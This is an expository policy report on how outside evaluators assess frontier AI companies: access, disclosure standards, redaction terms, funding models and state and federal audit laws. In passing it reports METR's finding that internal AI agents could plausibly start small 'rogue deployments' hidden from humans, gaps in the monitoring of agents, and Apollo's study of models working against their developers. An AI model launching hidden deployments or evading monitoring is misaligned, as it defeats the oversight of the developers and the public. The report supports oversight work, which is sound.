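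If an evaluator picks 3,000 transcripts of internal use at random and finds no subversion, the evaluator can be 95% confident that subversion occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 transcripts. If the company has ten million transcripts, that still allows for nearly 10,000 cases. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator would recognise every case. If the company chose the transcripts, the evaluator could learn very little about the others.

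Evaluators who must request each record may also not know that an important one exists, and staff can help with this. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments recommends interviews and attendance at meetings, as well as access to systems and documents, so that evaluators can compare what the company wrote down with what its employees do. Evaluators may still miss things, since employees can hold back or move a sensitive discussion elsewhere. The paper proposes that companies grant any access an evaluator requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and explain each refusal. Under its terms with Transluce, OpenAI decides whether to grant access.

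OpenAI also has considerable influence over the questions outside assessors ask. In September, it published the four areas and seven principles it wanted them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, so it has some freedom to investigate what OpenAI has not.

### Theft and trade secrets

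Companies have real reasons to limit access. A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are among their most valuable property. Even partial access can reveal secrets. For example, an outsider may be able to work out details of a model's size and design from its log-probabilities. A helpful-only version could assist a criminal. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

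Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. The theft exposed no secret models, but a similar theft from an evaluator with deeper remote access could be far more serious.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to make these worries more specific. Their report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It contains a matrix that sets six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

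- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended.

The report gives each combination an indicative severity rating, matches the risks with technical, procedural or contractual protections, and names who is responsible for them. With this breakdown, a company can't reasonably refuse all access because of a risk that applies to only one type. If it fears that an evaluator's login will still work after the project ends, it can set an expiry date. Google, which has an interest in the subject, supported work on the report financially or otherwise, though evaluators and outside researchers also took part.

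Controlled environments reduce many of these risks. Evaluators can study internals through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work on site with company laptops, limited permissions and a log of what they open. Lawyers in American patent cases already work under similar controls, inspecting an opponent's source code on a secured computer without being able to take copies away. Working on site exposes evaluators to more information by accident, such as overheard conversations. A waiting period before they may join a competitor would help. With strict enough terms, evaluators could be a smaller risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

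These controls can work against the evaluator, because a company that logs everything an evaluator does can see which tests the evaluator is preparing and which records it finds suspicious. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the evaluator's privacy needs protection as well as the company's, partly to keep test questions secret. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep data hidden from the people running it, could in principle protect both. But Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

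### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a different objection in its title and discusses how to ensure that the results of the promised access are useful. An evaluator can have a desk, a laptop and many permissions without running a test that could show the company to be wrong. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's access to Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

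The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how an evaluator's access can fall short. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned. They could question staff and obtain more transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More permissions would have let them query the model and examine the data, but they would still have had to rely on the agents.

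Even people with very good access may disagree about what they have seen. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with a high level of access studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about what it meant.

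## What must be published, and who may hold it back?

Anyone relying on an outside check needs to know what the company did in its own tests, what the evaluator found, and what the two agreed about access and publication. Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, but they also have a reason to hide results that look bad, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applied. Voluntary standards now cover all of these disclosures, but evaluation agreements in 2026 still let companies hold back a lot of evidence. The better agreements at least let the evaluator say that something is missing.

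### What a company should say about its own tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company should publish when it tests whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The name stands for a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks only, not attempts to break a model's safeguards or trials with human volunteers. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

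| Category | Examples of what the company should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, which results would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, the scoring method and any checks on the graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts and tools |
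| Performance | Average or best scores, the number of runs and the margin of error |
| Baseline | How human experts did on the test, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and notable disagreements about it |

The last category is the most demanding. A company should say what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether it wrote this down before running the test. Without that commitment, a company that gets a worrying score can decide afterwards that the test was not very important. STREAM also asks how long staff had to study the results before release.

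STREAM measures the quality of the report, not of the test, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. The report would still be useful, because outside experts could see from it that the test was bad.

### How three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it counted, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion.

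The reports met a smaller share of the criteria on individual tests than in that combined total. The Claude report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly on its best-documented test, while the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 on any test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. It stated that it had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out. The easier format may have reached its ceiling and so failed to show a difference between the two models. Without an explanation of this possible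 limit, a reader who saw two identical scores could easily have concluded that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1.

The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the rest. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts had taken the harder format. Even so, matching an expert suggests a quite different level of danger from outperforming an earlier model.

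The three researchers who assigned these scores had all helped write STREAM, and they admit that other people could reasonably grade the same reports differently. The reports date from spring 2025, before the standard came out, so the companies were not ignoring it. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But they chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published no report at all for their leading models.

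### Five conditions for outside evaluators

STREAM covers what companies report, while AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators and their agreements with companies. METR (2025) describes AEF-1 as addressing the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR's staff helped write the standard, and METR was one of the first to adopt it, along with Transluce and SecureBio.

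After the companies' pledges in September 2026, the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which offers AEF-1 as one example of how to turn its demands into fixed terms. More than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The letter sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and payment should not depend on the findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
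- **Differing views.** Each company should bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings or reasonable methods, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
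- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The third condition allows redactions only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. This is much narrower than a general right to keep things confidential. But a company could still argue that most facts about how it trains its models are intellectual property, and the letter doesn't say who would settle such a dispute.

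Several signatories run evaluation organisations that would gain from these conditions, though they signed in a personal capacity. Their interest is a reason to look closely at the demands for access and funding. Publishing the terms would also limit the evaluators' own freedom somewhat, since it would expose any weak agreement they had accepted.

### A review that a company could leave silently

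METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows what an evaluator may have to give up for companies to take part. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.

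METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information about themselves METR could release, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR expected this to become considerably easier for them within months.

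The companies had no right to approve the final report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. METR calls this an improvement because under some earlier arrangements it needed a company's approval to publish.

But any company could have left the project without explanation, at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not have told the public. METR also describes how its need for good relations with the companies affected the report:

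- It objected to a redaction only if the redaction seemed fairly serious.
- It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported its main claims disappeared without a note.
- It tried not to draw attention to comparisons between the companies.
- It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

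The last of these is less serious than it sounds, because a careful writer would drop a weak and marginal claim about anyone. The unmarked redactions matter more. METR stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement about what was important. The lack of comparisons is also a loss, since a customer or regulator would probably want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring.

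METR stands by its conclusions, and it could have chosen not to disclose any of this. By disclosing it, METR made the report more credible than if it had simply called the report independent.

Silent exits, in which a company leaves a review before publication and nobody announces it, would do the most damage if they became normal. Suppose evaluators begin 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 30, and half of the companies with a serious problem leave before publication. The public sees 85 reports, of which 15, or about 18%, describe a serious problem, while the true share is 30%. If the evaluators had to announce every exit, readers would know that between 15 and 30 of the 100 reviews had found a serious problem.

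Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments discusses a compromise in which a company could still block the findings, but the evaluator would always publish the purpose and dates of the review. A public register of reviews, similar to the test database in H.R. 8890, could provide the same information. A company that withdrew from a review for an innocent reason might be unfairly suspected, but it could publish the reason.

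### Redacting the evidence but not the finding

OpenAI and Apollo Research agreed on more specific terms in November 2026. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards models for working against their developers, and one on testing, internal use and detection. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
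- Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.
- Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Apollo Research calls its right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and regards OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. The table compares these terms with two earlier arrangements:

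| Arrangement | What the company could hold back | What readers could learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Any non-public information about itself, or its whole participation | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant, but no silent exits |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work and its terms | How much the redactions mattered |
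| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Confidential evidence, and unconfirmed statements by staff | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |

The rule against removing unfavourable findings is a clear improvement. It resembles the limits Amodei proposed for Anthropic, which would allow redactions for security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other parties' confidential information.

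It will be hard to apply, though, because the most unfavourable findings are often sensitive for other reasons. If Apollo discovered that OpenAI's monitoring missed a certain kind of sabotage, the details would embarrass OpenAI and also help anyone who wanted to exploit the gap. OpenAI could honestly ask Apollo to leave them out on security grounds. Apollo could still publish its conclusion that the monitoring had a serious gap, but readers would have to trust that conclusion without seeing the details.

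The rule about employees also has a sensible purpose. A remark over lunch may be wrong, out of date or about a different project, and OpenAI shouldn't have to answer for it as if it were an official statement. But employees know some facts that aren't in any record. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff routinely ignore a certain type of alert. Apollo can publish this if the records confirm it. If the records don't mention it and OpenAI won't attest to it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and that Apollo's conclusions are weaker as a result.

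Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising assessments around the developer's claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove. If the evaluator publishes the exact claim and its verdict, readers know the result even when some of the evidence is redacted, and the developer would find it harder to argue that the verdict itself is confidential.

### Lawsuits and closed accounts

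Embedded evaluators have contracts, but many other researchers test AI products as ordinary customers. Their tests of a model's safeguards can look like attempts to misuse it, so the company may close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of service.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make two commitments to researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they act in good faith and in the public interest, and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts for the same work.

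How well a safe harbour protects a researcher depends on who decides whether they acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves. A researcher who embarrassed either company would have had little protection, because that company would have judged their motives. The proposal therefore treats an independent judgement of good faith as its most important condition.

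A safe harbour would not make companies hand over dangerous material or tolerate real harm, which is one reply to the possible objection that criminals would claim to be researchers. The security industry has also dealt with a similar problem for years. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to take legal action over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a November paper on the conditions for outside evaluation, still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks researchers face, although it cites the 2024 proposal instead of new cases.

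Charnock and colleagues recommend writing a safe harbour into embedded evaluators' contracts as well, covering testing within the agreed scope and findings reported through the agreed process. An evaluator who went outside the scope would lose the protection, so the contract would have to define the scope precisely. They also want contracts to preserve evaluators' whistleblower rights, so that a confidentiality clause could not stop someone from reporting a serious danger to the authorities.

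None of this would stop a company from declining to invite an evaluator back. In explaining its own caution, METR mentions no threats and says only that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies".

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who talk to evaluators also take risks. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

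OpenAI said that the three had committed a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say what information was involved.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

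The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not described the breach, and the researchers have a stake in how people see their dismissal. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a genuine confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who have caused it trouble.

The dismissals' effect on future evaluations may not depend much on the answer. The researchers wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If engineers have read that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to METR, but don't know what he did wrong, they will probably be more careful with the next evaluator.

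Under Apollo's terms, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard in order to get an attestation, and in a small team this could reveal who said it. The Forum's letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but its condition on retaliation mentions only evaluators. A company could fix much of this by writing down what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. This would also help OpenAI, which could then point to the specific rule someone had broken.

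### Hazardous details and tiered reports

Some details should stay out of public reports. Publishing a full set of questions about making a biological weapon might teach somebody how to make one, and could contaminate later tests. A description of an unrepaired gap in a company's monitoring could help an attacker. A company's methods for getting the best out of a model may be worth a lot of money to competitors. A company may also prefer not to share board minutes or incident reports with an evaluator, because a court could later force the disclosure of what it shared.

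Each of these problems has a fairly narrow solution. A company can publish one sample question and black out the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI did with test material in 2024. An evaluator can wait to publish a gap until the company has fixed it, and this can be quick. When METR found that Anthropic was failing to monitor some agents that other agents had started, Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. STREAM recommends that a company give details that must stay secret to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about what it saw.

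Broader secrecy has a poor record in other industries. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients faced serious heart risks. Patients needed to know about the data even though they were commercially sensitive.

The usual answer is a tiered report, in which different readers receive different amounts of detail. Charnock and colleagues propose roughly the following:

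| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| A senior employee responsible for safety | The findings and recommendations, with formal responsibility for the company's response |
| The board or another oversight body | Serious concerns, or ones that the company has not dealt with |
| A government body | In exceptional cases, a largely unredacted report |
| The public | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions |

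The company would also publish which recommendations it accepted and how it planned to carry them out. The evaluator would keep control of the public text and state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues considered weaker options, including announcing only that a review had taken place, but warned that this could give people a false sense of security.

The government tier is the hardest to establish while evaluations are voluntary, because a company may refuse to host an evaluator who can report it to the authorities. Yet this tier may be the most valuable in an emergency, because the government may be able to order a company to stop using a dangerous model. The company's board could also give that order but may not want to, and a public report can only put pressure on the company.

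Under a tiered system, evaluators also have to protect the confidential information they receive. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports show how much a tiered system depends on what the trusted reader is asked to check. For the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and commented on the redactions in the public one, so readers of the public version have an independent opinion about what is missing. The report on automated research also relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the survey of 16 employees. But Anthropic did not ask for comments on specific redactions in that report, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate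 to leave the evidence out. METR still published its view that the evidence was inadequate, but other experts could not check whether this criticism was fair because they could not see the evidence.

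## Who pays and licenses the evaluators, and which laws require them?

AI companies usually choose their outside evaluators, and they either pay for the work or control the access it requires. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor of their choice every year. California and Connecticut have passed laws to approve or register evaluators without requiring any developer to use them. Two federal proposals provide for checks every six months, but neither has become law.

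### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

An evaluator paid by a company usually hopes to be hired again the next year. Only a few companies build frontier models, so each is a large customer. An evaluator that earned its income equally from five developers would lose a fifth of it if one left over a harsh report. Even if nobody asks for a favourable result, the evaluator may soften a sentence or accept an explanation it would otherwise have tested.

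The pressure is greater if the company can easily switch evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade securities built from mortgages, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another. Investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed.

A company that can try several evaluators is more likely to get a flawed model approved, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator would reject the model 80% of the time. A company that has to accept the first verdict has a 20% chance of approval. If it can try four evaluators whose judgements are independent, the chance that at least one approves the model is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Real evaluators would often notice the same flaw, so the true figure would be lower, but each extra attempt still helps the company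 unless somebody publishes the refusals. H.R. 8890 would give laboratories the same freedom to try again after a refusal.

Shared staff and friendships can also affect evaluators' independence. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. They quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and worry that people with similar ideas about AI risk will overlook the same things. Evaluators also help write the proposals for reform. Brundage and colleagues' plan for frontier AI auditing has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all win work under it. These co-authors are also among the people who know most about the subject, so excluding everyone with ties would leave few qualified evaluators.

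### Where the money comes from now

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. It has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it has used free model access and computing credits. It still depends on the companies' cooperation, because a company that dislikes its findings can stop inviting it. Apollo Research also started with charitable grants, and its pilot at OpenAI can continue only while OpenAI wants it to.

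In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as creating a "full-service evaluation practice". Accenture is so large that one developer's fee probably has little influence on it. But it also earns money helping other businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when AI products in general appear safe.

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Department of Commerce. Neither needs developers' money, but both depend on politicians, who may want the AI industry to grow quickly. Both have also relied largely on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to unreleased models.

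### Letting companies pay but not choose

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund that AI companies would be required by law to pay into in advance. Each company's fees would reflect how many models it has, how often they change and how complex the assessments are. A fund administrator, which neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern, would assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would discard bids that lacked the necessary expertise or security before comparing the costs of the rest.

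The company could object to its assigned evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not choose the replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages of the work. Payment would not depend on a favourable result. It also would not rise with the number of failures found, because that would give the evaluator a reason to exaggerate. Part of the money would be set aside for repeat tests that neither the company nor the first evaluator could veto.

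The existing models that Kalkar and colleagues draw on are only partial precedents:

| Existing arrangement | What companies pay for | How far it supports the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), US | A body that oversees the auditors of public companies | Fees are compulsory, but each company still hires its own auditor |
| Financial Conduct Authority, UK | A "skilled person" review that the regulator demands | The regulator may appoint the reviewer, but sometimes the firm does |
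| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust that supports a board reviewing Meta's content decisions | Meta can't dismiss members by itself, but the trust needs Meta to keep adding money |
| Drug review fees, US | The FDA's review of new drugs | Companies must pay and can't go to another reviewer |

The drug fees come closest, because the company pays but doesn't choose its reviewer. However, a reviewer whose budget comes from an industry has some reason to keep that industry content, even if no single company can cut the budget. A pooled fund would have the same drawback.

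Brundage and colleagues are less specific about payment. They want the field to urgently explore alternatives. In the meantime, they recommend disclosing financial relationships and using standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. These measures would be much quicker to arrange than a compulsory fund, which needs legislation and several institutions that do not yet exist.

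### Cooling-off periods

An evaluator may also hope for a job at the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods before people move from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer.

California considered a rule like this and then weakened it. Earlier drafts of the state's new law on AI auditors, reproduced with the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating the day after it ends. The law is stricter about moves in the other direction, since an audit firm may not assign to the audit anyone who, during the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for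 the subject of the audit.

Longer waiting periods may discourage people from becoming evaluators by limiting their next job. But an evaluator who expects to apply for a job at the company has a conflict of interest before any negotiations begin, and the final law does not address it.

### Who checks the evaluators?

An evaluator assigned by a fund administrator can be free from pressure and still do poor work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. Accreditation would have several tiers and specialties, since someone who understands cybersecurity may know little about biology.

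Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review a random sample of completed evaluations, those with the most serious consequences, and those that drew credible complaints. The random sample matters because complaints reveal only failures that somebody noticed. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to pay for further work, and one with serious or repeated faults would receive no new assignments.

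They also suggest proficiency testing for evaluators, like that used for forensic laboratories. An accredited body could, for example, give evaluators a model with a known hidden fault and see who finds it. Where possible, the test would look like an ordinary assignment, so that evaluators couldn't take special care with it the way medical laboratories can with their proficiency samples.

### What an independent verification organisation would do

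The independent verification organisation (IVO) model, in which licensed bodies would judge AI systems against set criteria, combines several of these ideas. Fathom, a group that promotes the model, quotes Johns Hopkins University professor Gillian Hadfield as saying that the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify whether a system meets them, and companies opt in for the benefits of verification.

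In much of its current work, METR can choose its own questions and publish an opinion on the evidence, while an IVO would apply criteria that somebody else had written. Kalkar and colleagues think an IVO's findings should be evidence for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, who would decide what to do about them. They also think many uses of AI need no outside check. A company might need one for a model that screens job applicants, for example, but not for the same model when it drafts emails.

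A voluntary scheme has to reward companies for joining, usually with legal protection. But the more protection a pass gives in court, the more a company gains by finding a lenient independent verification organization (IVO). Licensing helps only if the licensing body removes lenient IVOs.

### Illinois requires an audit of the company's own plan

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law borrows many of its main duties from earlier laws in California and New York. Its main addition is an annual audit. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but the law firm Akerman says neither earlier law has a clear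 mechanism for verifying that developers follow their plans.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control.

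From January 1, 2028, the company must hire a third party each year to audit whether it has complied with these requirements, including its own plan. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets the material it reasonably needs, under any security rules the company imposes. The company publishes a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

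The main weakness is that the company also writes the plan it is audited against. It decides which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them, so it could adopt an undemanding plan, follow it and pass. The law offers some protection by requiring the company to publish the plan and justify any material change to it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, but doesn't independently judge whether its models are safe.

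Illinois also doesn't license the auditors or check their work. It will charge large developers a share of the cost of running the law, so it already has a small pooled fund, but the money goes to the state agency, not the auditors.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share. A critical audit report would probably worry them more than the fine.

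### California registers evaluators without requiring audits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and to report to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. It does not require developers to use outside evaluators. In September 2026, California added two laws about the evaluators.

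The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site. The company being assessed may pay the IVO reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Under the law, no developer has to hire an IVO. An audit that follows the state's standards can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but it doesn't settle the case.

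According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a new commission to publish both minimum standards and more advanced ones, so that buyers could see which systems did substantially better than the law requires. The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency.

From 2029, the second law, AB 1405, prohibits anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" audit without registering. Covered audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so a study of how well a model can write malicious code might not count. Auditors may not review their own work, and they must state in their reports what they could not assess.

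Registration is weak evidence that an auditor is good. Applicants list their certifications, describe their services in up to 500 words and explain their procedures, but they don't have to pass a test. The register must include a statement that California does not endorse the auditors listed. The main benefit of registration is that the public can see who does this work and report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors for it.

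### Pilots, federal bills and the White House accord

Connecticut plans to start with a pilot of the IVO model. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of HB 5222, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations for the pilot. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) described the purpose of a nearly identical section in an earlier bill as evaluating whether third parties can help ensure compliance with state AI and data privacy laws. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can use the result to support their side in civil cases.

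The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. Like H.R. 8890, it will lapse on January 3, 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. It also provides for audits twice a year, with CAISI as the main licensing body.

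The draft could weaken oversight by overriding some state AI laws and by protecting IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, because few organisations would accept the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them. But under the draft, an IVO could not be sued for carelessness, so preventing careless work would depend heavily on how actively CAISI supervised it. Illinois will let developers comply with its law by following a federal rule that the state designates, if that rule requires substantially equivalent independent audits.

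The White House accord is voluntary and includes a general promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues criticise it for endorsing the current system of self-regulation.

The European Union has gone further than most American states. Its AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them do this themselves. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also commit to using qualified independent evaluators. The code makes exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, and for a company that searches properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

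| Measure | Status | Must developers use an outside evaluator? | What it does about evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Sets conditions but licenses nobody |
| California SB 53 | Law | No | Nothing |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | No | Designates IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration from 2029 | No | Registers auditors |
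| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, pilot programme | No | Approves up to five IVOs |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | No | Orders a study of IVOs |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill introduced in December 2025 | No | Would license IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, every six months | Would license IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, every six months | Would license IVOs |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law, with a voluntary code | Only companies that sign the code, with exceptions | Sets conditions for signatories |
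| White House accord | Voluntary | No legal duty | Nothing |

### Capture and box-ticking

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the people who are supposed to check it. Under SB 813, the working groups that help develop California's criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know the technology, but they might favour tests that their own models already pass. The law partly guards against this, because competitors have some reason to point out each other's weaknesses and the agency makes the final decision. Kalkar and colleagues propose a stricter scheme, in which companies could give technical advice on assignments but not vote on them.

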